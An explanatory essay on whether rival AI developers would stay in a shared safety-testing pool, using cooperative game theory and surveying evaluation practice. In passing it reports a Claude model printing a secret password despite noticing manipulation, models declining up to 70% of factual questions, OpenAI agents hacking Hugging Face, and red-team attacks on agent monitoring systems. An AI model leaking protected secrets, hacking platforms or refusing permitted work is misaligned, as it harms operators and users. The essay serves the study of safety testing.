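# Can a regulator keep AI developers in a shared safety-testing pool when its cooperative game has an empty core?

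## Shared safety testing and the problem of an empty core

The companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, called frontier models, test them for dangerous abilities and behavior before release. Much of this work is similar from one company to the next, so rival developers could save money by forming a testing pool, in which they share safety tests, results, evaluators or facilities, and split the costs. Cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how groups form and divide what they gain, explains why such a pool might not hold together even if it saves every member money. The game may have an empty core, which means that no way of dividing the savings leaves every group of members at least as well off as it would be on its own. A regulator who wants all the developers in one pool must then change the game with payments or penalties, or accept the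 instability.

### What a safety test is

A safety test, or model evaluation, measures what a model can do, what it tends to do and what harm could follow. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a guide to complying with the European Union's AI Act, lists methods including question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming and human uplift studies. In red-teaming, testers attack the model as an adversary would. Human uplift studies compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help.

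In one of OpenAI's tests, testers hide a password in the model's instructions, tell the model to keep it secret, and then send repeated messages to try to extract it. The score is the proportion of attempts that the model correctly refuses. OpenAI (2025) ran this test on two Claude models from its rival Anthropic, and both got a perfect score, as did OpenAI's own o3. In another trial, a Claude model wrote in its reasoning that the user was trying to manipulate it, but still printed the password.

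Test results can stop a developer from releasing a model. Developers that sign the EU code promise to go ahead with a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable, and otherwise to withhold it, restrict it or add safeguards and assess it again. Signing is voluntary, but CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, points out that EU regulators will presume that companies following the code comply with the AI Act. This gives developers a strong reason to sign. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. A pool of frontier developers would therefore be a game with few players, and the loss of even one would matter.

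A model can do well on a safety test and still be unsafe. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, on the OECD's AI policy website, cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that evaluations often fail to predict how models perform in the real world, because scores are too high or the test environment differs from the place of use. Coverage is also patchy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside evaluators who concentrate on biological, chemical, nuclear, cyber and deception risks when developers give them private information, and who have put little effort into checking whether a developer's safeguards are good enough for a clearly defined threat. A pool that only made today's tests cheaper would not close those gaps.

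### Why rivals would share the work

The most obvious reason for developers to share safety testing is to save time and resources. Samwald and colleagues acknowledge that assessing these risks takes significant amounts of both, and they mention shared evaluation methods and infrastructure as a way to work more efficiently. One developer can often adapt another's test for its own model, and the two can often share a secure laboratory or a team of virologists.

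Rivals also look for different faults. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal tests on the other's public models, after relaxing some safeguards that would have interfered. OpenAI found that the Claude models were worse than its own reasoning models at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. The Claude models also declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in OpenAI's tests for made-up facts. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in scenarios outside OpenAI's usual priorities, including whistleblowing. OpenAI later wrote that shared testing software and more standardization would make the next round easier. The two companies also nearly agreed to stress-test each other's AI, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*.

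In mid-September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned a joint standards body without government oversight, which they hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The body would set standards for testing before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), but the planners have not said what enforcement powers it would have. They also have not decided whether it should run tests itself. Some of them doubt that CAISI, the US government's testing center, has the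 resources to do everything necessary, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of the plan.

A regulator could want a pool so that developers stop paying for the same test many times over and can put the money into harder tests. A pool could also give every model the same test under the same conditions, which would let the regulator compare the results. In the 2025 exercise, OpenAI warned that differences in access and familiarity ruled out exact comparisons. The regulator also has reason to want every developer to join, because the one that stays out may be the one whose model most needs testing. But if all the members rely on one test, a flaw in it will hide the same fault in every model, so a sensible pool would keep a variety of tests and share access to them.

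### Players, surplus and the core

*Coordinating Multiagent Industrial Symbiosis* (Yazdanpanah, Yazan and Zijm, 2020) studies industrial symbiosis, in which factories use each other's waste as inputs. It treats the sharing of savings among these firms as a cooperative game, shows that the core can be empty once three firms take part, and proposes a rule of taxes and subsidies to keep the firms together. AI developers who share tests would face the same problem in dividing their savings, so that rule is a natural first candidate for a regulator, although it was designed for factories.

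The players in the testing game are the developers, and N stands for the set of all of them. A coalition, S, is any group of players, from one developer up to N itself. The coalition of everyone is the full pool; game theorists call it the grand coalition. Each coalition has a surplus, v(S), which is what its members save by testing together instead of separately. Yazdanpanah and colleagues define it by subtraction:

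v(S) = T(S) − O(S)

Here T(S) is the total the members would spend separately, and O(S) is the total they would spend together, including the cost of organizing the cooperation. A single developer has nobody to share with, so its surplus is zero.

The theory assumes transferable utility, meaning that the members of a coalition can divide its surplus among themselves however they like. In a testing pool, they would do this by making cash side payments to one another. The assumption is only an approximation when members also care about things that are hard to transfer, such as a month's lead over a competitor.

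A second assumption is superadditivity. For any two coalitions S and R with no member in common,

v(S ∪ R) ≥ v(S) + v(R)

In words, two groups that merge save at least as much as they would have saved apart, so the full pool saves at least as much as any set of smaller groups it could split into. This is plausible for safety tests but not certain. If adding a rival requires expensive precautions against leaks, the merged group could save less than its parts did separately, and a regulator who cared only about cost would have no reason to want the full pool.

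Suppose that the full pool has formed and its members must agree on a division of v(N). Write x(S) for the combined share that the division gives to the members of S. The division is in the core if it meets two conditions:

x(N) = v(N), and x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S

A division of the savings is in the core if the members hand out exactly what they have saved and no coalition could get more by leaving. *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues, 2009) says that a coalition S "blocks" a division that gives it less than it could get by leaving, so that x(S) < v(S).

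Whether a division in the core is fair is a separate matter. The usual standard of fairness is the Shapley value. Imagine that the developers join the pool one at a time and that each receives whatever its arrival adds to the surplus. The amount depends on the order, so take the average over all possible orders. For developer i, in a game with n players, this comes to

φ(i) = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

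where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, and s is the number of members in S. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. No other division hands out the whole surplus, treats developers with equal contributions equally, gives nothing to a developer that adds nothing to any group, and stays consistent when two games merge into one.

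A fair division of savings can be unstable. In Yazdanpanah and colleagues' three-firm example, the three possible pairs can save 4, 5 and 4 units, and all three firms together can save 6. Under the Shapley value, the two firms in the strongest pair get about 4.3 units between them, but they could save 5 by leaving together.

The core is never empty when two players share a positive surplus. Each gets nothing alone, so any split that leaves neither with a loss is in the core. The 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic is therefore poor evidence that a pool of three or more developers would last, because the core of a larger pool can be empty.

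### Three developers and $24 million

Suppose that three developers, A, B and C, can save money by testing together. The figures here are invented and don't estimate any real company's savings. A developer testing alone saves nothing, any two can save $18 million a year together, and all three can save $24 million. The game is superadditive because merging separate groups always raises the total savings.

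Let a, b and c be the three developers' shares, in millions of dollars. To keep every pair from leaving, the division has to meet three conditions:

a + b ≥ 18
a + c ≥ 18
b + c ≥ 18

Add them up. Each share appears twice on the left, so 2(a + b + c) ≥ 54, and therefore a + b + c ≥ 27. The three pairs' conditions require $27 million and the pool has saved only $24 million. No division can satisfy all three, and the core is empty. (For larger games there is a general version of this check, the Bondareva–Shapley test.)

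The table shows a few possible divisions. A pair is content if its members together get at least 18.

| Shares of A, B, C ($ million) | A and B get | A and C get | B and C get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 9, 9, 6 | 18 | 15 | 15 |
| 12, 6, 6 | 18 | 18 | 12 |

The equal split in the first row is also the Shapley value, because the three developers are interchangeable. It leaves every pair $2 million short. The other two rows satisfy some pairs at the expense of the rest. No split can satisfy all three pairs, because their totals always add up to $48 million, so at least one pair must get $16 million or less.

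A second developer adds $18 million to the pool's savings, but a third adds only $6 million. If the entire saving came from building one $18 million set of tests instead of several, three developers would save $36 million and could easily divide it in a stable way. One possible explanation for the lower figure is that a third rival adds $12 million in costs, because the pool has to adapt its tests to another model, protect another company's secrets and settle more disputes over method. Costs that grow with the pool can empty the core, which sharing a fixed cost would not do by itself.

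### What an empty core implies

In a game with an empty core, some group always has a reason to abandon the current plan, as Bachrach and colleagues point out. Under the equal split, each developer gets $8 million. A and B can leave and take $9 million each, which leaves C with nothing. C can then offer A $10 million and keep $8 million for itself. That leaves B with nothing, so B can offer C $9 million. The pairs are no more secure than the full pool, because the developer left out can always make one of the partners a better offer.

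In the example, the full pool saves more than any other arrangement, and $6 million of savings disappears every time a pair breaks away. As Bachrach and colleagues observe, the full group may fall apart even though it is the best outcome for the players as a whole, which gives an outside authority such as a regulator a reason to pay to keep it together.

A pool with an empty core could still last for years on habit, long contracts or fear of bad publicity. The inequalities that define the core leave out time, contracts and caution. Moving to a new partner takes months of negotiation, and a developer that gives up a sure $8 million for $9 million may be the one left out in the next round. Managers who foresee this may stay where they are. Conversely, a pool with a stable division available may still fail, because the developers may never find that division or agree on it. When the core is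 empty, no division of the savings is enough on its own to hold the members in place, so a regulator who depends on the pool for each new generation of models would want to know what else keeps them there.

In theory, a regulator can restore stability by offering a large enough outside payment on condition that every developer stays, since there will always be a way to divide the enlarged total that no coalition blocks. It is much less clear whether such a rule would work among AI developers in practice. The definitions above treat each coalition's surplus, v(S), as known, but only the developers are in a position to estimate it, and they have an interest in the answer. The definitions also assume that a coalition's surplus depends only on its own members, even though a developer that leaves the pool, tests less and releases its model sooner can take customers from those who stayed.

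## Estimating what developers would save by testing together

To tell whether the core is empty, a regulator needs a surplus figure for every coalition, including those that will never form. Three developers can form four groups of two or more, and six can form 57. Nobody can run a trial for each group, so the regulator has to price the parts of a testing program and work out what each group would pay for them.

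### From costs to savings

The surplus is T(S) − O(S), the cost of testing separately minus the cost of testing together. The developers' own accounts can supply T(S). O(S) is harder to estimate because it is usually the cost of an arrangement that doesn't exist yet.

It helps to split the spending into parts. Let f be the cost of work that a coalition has to do only once, such as writing a set of questions about virology. Let u(i) be what developer i has to spend on its own model whatever the others do, such as the computing time to put those questions to it. Let k(S) be the cost of organizing the cooperation, including contracts, security and staff time. If f is the same for everyone, a coalition of s developers faces these costs:

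T(S) = s × f + Σ u(i)

O(S) = f + Σ u(i) + k(S)

Subtract the second from the first, and the surplus is

v(S) = (s − 1) × f − k(S)

The u(i) terms cancel because they cover testing that developer i would have to pay for inside the pool as well, so the regulator can ignore them even when they are large. The estimate depends on how much work the developers duplicate and how much cooperating costs them. For k(S), the cost of cooperating within coalition S, the regulator should use the cheapest arrangement open to that coalition, since a group thinking of leaving would choose it.

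T(S) and O(S) also have to describe the same tests. OpenAI commissioned outside assessments of GPT-5 in areas such as deception, laboratory planning and hacking, and says such work supplements its own evaluations. A pool that only added tests would make testing more thorough but not cheaper, and its surplus could be negative. Any sharing that would continue without the pool reduces costs on both sides of the subtraction, so it adds nothing to v(S). v(S) also excludes benefits to outsiders, such as safer models for the public.

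### What can be pooled and what runs out

Developers could pool some resources that any number of them can use at once, and others with limited capacity, where one developer's use leaves less for the rest.

| What is pooled | Can every member use it at once? | What limits the saving |
|---|---|---|
| Test suites | Yes | Adapting the tests to each model |
| Results | Yes | Most results describe only one model |
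| Incident reports | Yes | Secrecy |
| Expert evaluators | No | Working hours |
| Secure facilities | Until they are full | Capacity |
| Computing time | No | Every model needs its own test runs |

The clearest saving would come from sharing test suites. In the 2025 exchange with Anthropic, OpenAI ran its internal tests on the Claude models through a public interface, with minimal adjustments, and found the tests "overall straightforward to run." This suggests that adapting a test of how a model answers prompts takes little work. It is weaker evidence about tests that require access to a company's internal systems. If a developer trains its model on a shared suite's questions, the score becomes meaningless and the pool has to write new questions.

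Test results are easy to copy, but one model's score reveals little about another company's model. Test methods are more reusable. A jailbreak that works on one model may work on a second, which saves the second developer the time of finding it. Developers can also save when several governments accept the same result. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls on governments to recognize one another's assessments where the requirements and methods are equivalent. A developer would get that saving even if no rival joined the pool, so it doesn't belong in the surplus.

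Incident reports are just as easy to copy, but secrecy is the main obstacle to sharing them. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Developers would be especially reluctant to show the commercially sensitive part to rivals, and competition law restricts what they may show each other.

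Evaluators' time is limited, so a virologist who spends March at one company can't spend it at another. A pool can save on recruitment and keep specialists from sitting idle between models, but it still has to pay for every week of work. Developers can share secure facilities up to a limit. If two developers each need a laboratory for 100 days a year, one laboratory is enough for both, and the pool saves the whole cost of the second. Once that laboratory is full, the next developer needs another. The savings therefore come in steps, and a smooth curve drawn through one or two known points could be badly wrong.

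Spending on testing may be shifting from work that developers can share, such as designing tests, to work that must be done separately at each company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model, shortly before release, miss some of the worst risks, because a model can do harm while only the company's own staff are using it and because the danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures. Apollo, which itself evaluates models, wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. If developers follow that advice, more of their testing budgets will go to people who study one company at a time, and the share that a pool could save will fall.

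### What developers share in late 2026

The broadest existing arrangement is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded nonprofit. Its director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee in June that its six members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share information. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds of information covered: vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data; threats, which are attempts to break into models or manipulate them; and capabilities of concern, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

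Members have used the agreement to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, which gives no estimate of the money saved. In November 2026 the Forum proposed a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) explains that the scale rates a jailbreak by how much capability it unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. A common scale should save each company the work of deciding for itself which of the exchanged reports are urgent.

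All of this concerns information, which every member can use at the same time. The Forum distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, in which a company usually reports to an authority after the event and the information goes one way. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) also called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage responsible sharing. The Forum has pooled some money too. In October 2023, it and several philanthropic donors announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million, which pays for new outside research and doesn't replace the members' own tests.

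The 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond sharing information. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools in the same month that the results came out, after OpenAI's programmers allegedly broke Anthropic's terms of service by using Claude while building new GPT models. A developer that opens its systems to a rival for safety tests has to make sure the rival doesn't use the access for anything else, and these precautions are part of k(S).

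The closest thing to a larger successor was a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. It was run by METR, an outside nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risk from agents that the companies use internally. The companies let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public evidence it could release, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. The four rivals shared an evaluator and a method without having to show one another their secrets.

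Since then, developers have given evaluators more access, but each has made its own arrangements. Anthropic is working with METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo, on November 16, 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but objected that the terms fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September. METR works with both companies under separate agreements, and a pool might save some of the cost of negotiating and securing each one.

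Developers gain less surplus from pooling their tests if a government runs the same tests on every developer's model at public expense. The UK's AI Security Institute says it has three years' experience of testing frontier models in partnership with industry and its American counterpart (*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026). It wants to help developers agree on good practice, not to impose requirements. In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026).

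The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could replace some of these separate arrangements. Stan reports that it is modeled on FINRA, the organization through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Early accounts, including *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), described a body that would test advanced models before deployment. If it only sets standards, members will still pay for their own test runs and will save mainly by no longer each designing the same tests.

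### Published figures for money, staff and time

No frontier developer appears to have published the full cost of its safety-testing program. There also seem to be no public figures for the cost of the 2025 mutual evaluation, a secure facility for testing frontier models, or negotiating an agreement between two rivals. The best published numbers come from METR, but they describe an evaluator's budget rather than a developer's costs.

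In a November 2025 progress report, METR (2025) described its three main areas of work as measuring capabilities, assessing risk and studying how to monitor AI agents. It estimated that each could make good use of about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million in all. By August 2026, METR had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Those sums also pay for basic research and investigations of incidents, so dividing them by the number of models tested would not give the price of a test.

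METR's evaluations are also nearly free for the developers. METR is funded mainly by donations and accepts no money from AI companies, though it does receive "significant free tokens," meaning free use of their models. An estimate based on developers' accounts would therefore leave out most of the cost of METR's work. If a pool hired paid evaluators to do the same work, its members would pay more even if the work became more efficient.

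In March 2026 METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents. In October it reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, which took one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, three weeks. Both exercises found new weaknesses. If we assume that a specialist's time costs $10,000 a week, the labor cost about $30,000 at Anthropic and $60,000 at OpenAI. A testing program that costs tens of millions of dollars must therefore spend most of its money on far more people or on something other than labor.

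Other projects were also small. Two METR staff members and a Redwood contractor produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined how OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's own report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight." Closer access takes more people. Six METR employees now work inside Anthropic with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR lists about 25 technical staff on its website, so it couldn't place six people at each of the Forum's six members without hiring more.

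Computing can cost far more than labor. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI told a security conference it had spent 3 million GPU hours investigating the Hugging Face incident (GPUs are the chips that run AI models). At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that computing would have cost $6 million. But this kind of cost belongs mostly in u(i), because another developer would have to search its own records with its own chips. A pool would avoid the cost only by preventing a second company from having the same accident.

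The cost of cooperating is the least documented. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reports that settling what the agreement would cover took about a year of work with the members' experts and lawyers, but it doesn't estimate what their time cost. Security adds to the cost. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public models and used up a substantial amount of its credit. In May they probed its public systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it increased its spending on security. An evaluator or facility that held every frontier developer's secrets would be a more attractive target and need more protection.

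### Where the $18 million and $24 million come from

We can now build the example of developers A, B and C from its parts, again with invented costs. Each developer would spend $30 million a year on its own testing program. For simplicity, we assume the members can share the whole program, so f is 30 and u(i) is zero. Each pair of developers that shares needs a secure agreement, which costs $12 million a year for lawyers, protected computers and staff to check that neither side misuses what it sees.

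| Developers testing together | Separate cost ($ million) | Joint cost ($ million) | Surplus ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Two | 60 | 30 + 12 = 42 | 18 |
| Three | 90 | 30 + 36 = 66 | 24 |

Each pair of developers needs its own agreement, so two developers need one and three need three. The third developer saves the group another $30 million but requires two new agreements, which together cost $24 million, so it adds only $6 million to the surplus.

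The cost of pairwise agreements rises quickly as more developers join. Adding a fourth developer would save $30 million but require three more agreements, which would cost $36 million. Six developers would need 15 agreements, and their joint bill would be $210 million, against $180 million if they all tested alone. The Forum's members avoided this problem by signing a single agreement. A central evaluator like METR also helps, because six companies would need only six agreements with it, and at $12 million each, their joint bill would be $102 million. Three companies would need three agreements with or without a central evaluator, so it would save them money only if it made each agreement cheaper.

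### Which numbers a regulator could measure

The $30 million is the easier figure to check. An auditor could add up the costs in a developer's payroll records, invoices and computing logs, although the developer may have reasons to misreport them. Deciding how much of the program is shareable takes judgment. Engineers could compare two companies' test suites and count the tests that do the same job, but they would disagree about near matches. A regulator that wants a variety of tests also would not want the pool to drop every duplicate.

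The $12 million is mostly a guess. The Forum's members could add up what they spent on lawyers and security for their agreement, and Anthropic and OpenAI could do the same for the 2025 exchange. Those figures would be useful, but they would cover only information sharing and tests on public models. Giving a rival's staff access to an unreleased model would require much stronger precautions. The largest cost might be the expected loss from a leak, which is the chance that a secret gets out multiplied by what the owner would lose, and neither number appears in anyone's accounts.

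Unfortunately, the answer depends heavily on the number that is hardest to measure. Let k now stand for the cost of one pairwise agreement. In the three-developer example a pair saves f − k, and all three save 2f − 3k. The three pairs' demands add up to 3 × (f − k). That total counts each developer twice, because each belongs to two pairs, so the three shares must come to at least half of it. A stable division therefore exists only if

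2f − 3k ≥ 1.5 × (f − k)

which simplifies to k ≤ f/3. With a $30 million program, the core is empty if an agreement costs more than $10 million. If it costs more than $15 million, the three developers together save less than two of them would. The case that calls for a regulator's help, in which the full pool is the cheapest arrangement but can't hold together, lies between $10 million and $15 million. An estimate of $12 million that is too high by a little over $2 million would lead the regulator to subsidize a pool that could have survived by itself.

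A regulator should therefore work with ranges. If agreements could plausibly cost anything from $6 million to $14 million, it can calculate the surpluses at both ends and see whether the conclusion changes, as it does here. A trial could narrow the range by having two developers share a single test under a full secure agreement and record the hours and equipment it takes. Even then, the regulator would have to guess what a third company would add, because it might be a closer competitor of one partner than of the other.

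## Checking whether the core is empty

Once a regulator has estimated a surplus for every coalition, it can check whether a stable division exists without testing divisions one by one. For developers A, B and C, we only had to add up what the three pairs demanded. With four or more developers, it is harder to see which demands to add and how much weight to give each. The Bondareva–Shapley theorem gives the general rule. The mathematician Olga Bondareva found it in 1963, and Lloyd Shapley derived it differently in *On balanced sets and cores* (1967).

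### Separate groups

The easiest check is to compare the full pool's savings with the total savings if it split into non-overlapping groups. If any split would save more, the core is empty, because the full pool doesn't have enough money to give each group what it could get alone. Wolansky (2015) proves in *On optimal partitions, individual values and cooperative games* that every game with a non-empty core passes this check.

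*On the closest balanced game* (Garcia-Segador, Grabisch and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which four companies decide that they would all benefit from working together. By the example's figures, the full group would earn 100, but three of the companies could earn 88 together while the fourth earned 32 alone, for a total of 120. The core is therefore empty, and there is no financial reason to keep the full group together, because the companies earn more in total by splitting up. A regulator should run this check first, because a testing pool that fails it costs more than some arrangement of smaller groups.

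Any superadditive game passes, including the one with A, B and C, so passing doesn't guarantee a non-empty core. Wolansky gives a three-player example with the same proportions, in which each pair is worth ¾ and the whole group is worth 1.

### Balancing weights

The stronger check lets developers belong to several coalitions part-time. Each coalition S has a weight λ(S), the fraction of the year it is active. No weight can be negative, and the weights of each developer's coalitions must add up to 1, a full year. Such weights are called balancing weights. If A, B and C each spend half the year with one partner and half with the other, each pair has a weight of ½. If the developers instead split into separate groups for the whole year, each group has a weight of 1.

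The weights are just a way to add up what the members could get elsewhere while counting each developer once, so nobody has to be able to follow the timetable. Three developers couldn't follow it, since whenever two of them are together the third is alone.

According to the theorem, the core is non-empty if and only if every set of balancing weights satisfies

Σ λ(S) v(S) ≤ v(N)

A game that meets this condition is called balanced. Any game with a stable division must be balanced. If x is in the core, then x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S. We can multiply each inequality by its coalition's weight and add the results. On the left, each developer's share is multiplied by the total weight of the coalitions that developer belongs to, which is 1, so the left side is x(N), which equals v(N). The right side is the weighted sum of the surpluses, so v(N) is at least as large as that sum.

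For A, B and C, a weight of ½ on each pair gives

½ × 18 + ½ × 18 + ½ × 18 = 27

The full pool saves only 24, so the core is empty. Wolansky shows that for three players in a superadditive game this is the only set of weights that needs checking. The core is non-empty exactly when

v(AB) + v(AC) + v(BC) ≤ 2 × v(ABC)

The industrial-symbiosis example from Yazdanpanah and colleagues also fails, but narrowly. Its pairs' surpluses add up to 13 units, and the limit is 12, twice the full group's surplus.

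### The linear programme and its dual

We still need to know that every balanced game has a stable division. The proof uses linear programming, a method for finding the largest or smallest value of a sum when the quantities in it have to obey a set of inequalities. Ask how little money would satisfy every smaller group:

minimize x(N), subject to x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S smaller than N

In the example the answer is $27 million, with $9 million for each developer. Every linear programme has a counterpart, called its dual, and here the dual is to find the most valuable timetable:

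maximize Σ λ(S) v(S), where the λ(S) are balancing weights on coalitions smaller than N

The most valuable timetable gives half the year to each pair and is also worth $27 million. The two answers always match, by a general theorem about linear programmes. So if no timetable is worth more than v(N), then v(N) is enough to satisfy every smaller group, and anything left over can go to any member. According to *On Scarf's theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games* (2025), Bondareva used linear programming to prove this result, while Shapley used the geometry of cones.

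A regulator would solve the first programme and compare the answer with v(N). If v(N) is at least as large as the answer, the solution also gives a division the regulator can propose to the developers. If v(N) is smaller, the coalitions with positive weights in the dual solution are the ones that make the core empty.

The regulator can also work directly from the bills. In *Algorithmic Solutions for Maximizing Shareable Costs*, Zou, Uetz and colleagues (2023) look for the most a group can charge its members in total before some of them would pay less by leaving. Any two of our developers can test together for $42 million, so the pool can't charge all three more than $63 million, or $21 million each. Its bill is $66 million, so the gap is $3 million either way. We return to this gap when we discuss the size of a subsidy.

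### A shortcut for identical developers

If the developers are interchangeable, the regulator only has to check whether the equal split is in the core. When a division is in the core, so is every division made by rearranging its shares among the developers. The average of all these divisions is also in the core, and that average is the equal split. So if the equal split isn't in the core, the core is empty.

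Write v(s) for the surplus of any group of s developers, out of n in all. The core is non-empty exactly when

v(s)/s ≤ v(n)/n for every s smaller than n

In other words, for the core to be non-empty, no smaller group can have a larger surplus per head than the full pool. The running example fails this condition because a pair saves $9 million per head and the full pool saves $8 million per head.

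The shortcut can mislead when developers differ. Suppose that A and B together can save $26 million, that either of them can save $17 million with C, and that all three can save $30 million. Average savings are $13 million per developer when A and B pair up and only $10 million in the full pool, but the full pool is still stable if A and B get $13 million each and C gets $4 million.

### Why sharing tests doesn't empty the core by itself

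A testing pool might not have this problem at all. Dehez and Tellone (2008), in *Data games*, model firms that share existing data, and in their model the core is never empty. They had in mind European chemical companies, which had to submit safety information on about 30,000 substances. Each firm owns some of the data, any number of firms can use the same data at once, and d(h) is the cost of producing item h again from scratch. A coalition's cost is whatever it would have to spend on the items that it lacks:

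C(S) = Σ d(h), over every item h that no member of S owns

The full pool owns all the data, so C(N) is zero. The firms have no cost to divide and only need to decide whether some of them should compensate others for their data. A set of payments is in the core if the payments add up to zero and no coalition pays more than C(S). Zero payments for every firm always meet both conditions, because C(S) is never negative. Other stable arrangements may exist in which the owners of rare data receive compensation.

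Suppose developer A has virology tests that would cost $6 million to replace, B has hacking tests worth $10 million, and C has deception tests worth $14 million. The full set would cost $30 million. Alone, A would have to spend $24 million to complete its set and B would have to spend $20 million. Together they lack only C's tests, so they would spend $14 million instead of $44 million, saving $30 million. The other two pairs also save $30 million each, and all three developers together save $60 million. Dehez and Tellone show that when no two firms own the same item, any s firms that pool their items save (s − 1) times the cost of the complete set.

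We get the same figures if the developers own nothing yet and jointly buy a new $30 million programme, provided that sharing it costs nothing. Two developers save $30 million and three save $60 million, which is $15 million each for a pair and $20 million each for the full pool, so the core is non-empty. It is also very large, because any group that left would have to pay the whole $30 million itself. The developers can therefore split the bill in any way that gives nobody a negative share.

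This game is convex, meaning that a newcomer adds at least as much to a large group as to a small one. The second and third developers each add $30 million. Shapley (1965), in *Notes on N-Person Games VII*, found that the Shapley value, the standard fair division, lies at the center of a convex game's core and is therefore stable. A game can have a non-empty core without being convex, and most data games aren't convex. Our running example isn't either, because the third developer adds less than the second.

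Filter, Möller and Özçep (2025) argue in *A Mechanism for Mutual Fairness in Cooperative Games with Replicable Resources* that classical cooperative game theory doesn't fully fit data and models, because it assumes resources can't be copied. This objection has less force here because the developers are dividing money, which they can spend only once, and the amount they save already reflects how easily tests can be copied.

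A more serious problem is that data games leave out the cost of sharing. In *On compensation schemes for data sharing within the european REACH legislation*, Béal and Deschamps (2014) confirm that the core is always non-empty but admit that the model assumes the firms agree on what the data cost and that nobody joins or leaves. The model also assumes that the data already exist and that handing them over is free. AI developers need new tests as their models improve, and they can't safely show those tests to a rival without contracts and security.

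### Sharing costs that grow with the pool

Return to the joint programme and add the cost of cooperation. As before, f is the cost of the programme and k is the cost of an agreement between one pair of members. A group of s developers contains s(s − 1)/2 pairs. *Quantifying Core Stability Relaxations in Hedonic Games* (2024) uses the same count for political parties that have to talk to one another to form a government. The surplus is

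v(s) = (s − 1) f − k s(s − 1)/2

When a group grows from s − 1 members to s, two things happen to the average member's bill. Its share of the programme falls from f/(s − 1) to f/s, a saving of f/[s(s − 1)]. Its share of the agreements rises by k/2. The surplus per head keeps growing as long as the saving is at least k/2. The saving shrinks as the group gets bigger, so if the last developer to join passes this test, all the earlier ones did too. The core of n identical developers is therefore non-empty only if

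n(n − 1) ≤ 2f/k

and whenever this holds, the equal split is stable. For three developers, this is the limit of f/3 that we found earlier, or $10 million for a $30 million programme.

We can rearrange the formula as k n(n − 1)/2 ≤ f, where the left side is the total cost of all the agreements. So the core is non-empty exactly when the agreements together cost no more than the programme the developers are sharing. In the running example, the agreements cost $36 million and the programme costs $30 million, so the core is empty.

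The table shows how quickly the limit falls for a $30 million programme. The last column comes from comparing the full pool with every way of splitting it into separate groups.

| Developers | Agreements | Highest cost per agreement with a non-empty core ($ million) | Highest cost per agreement at which the full pool is the cheapest arrangement ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 10 | 15 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 7.5 |
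| 5 | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| 6 | 15 | 2 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

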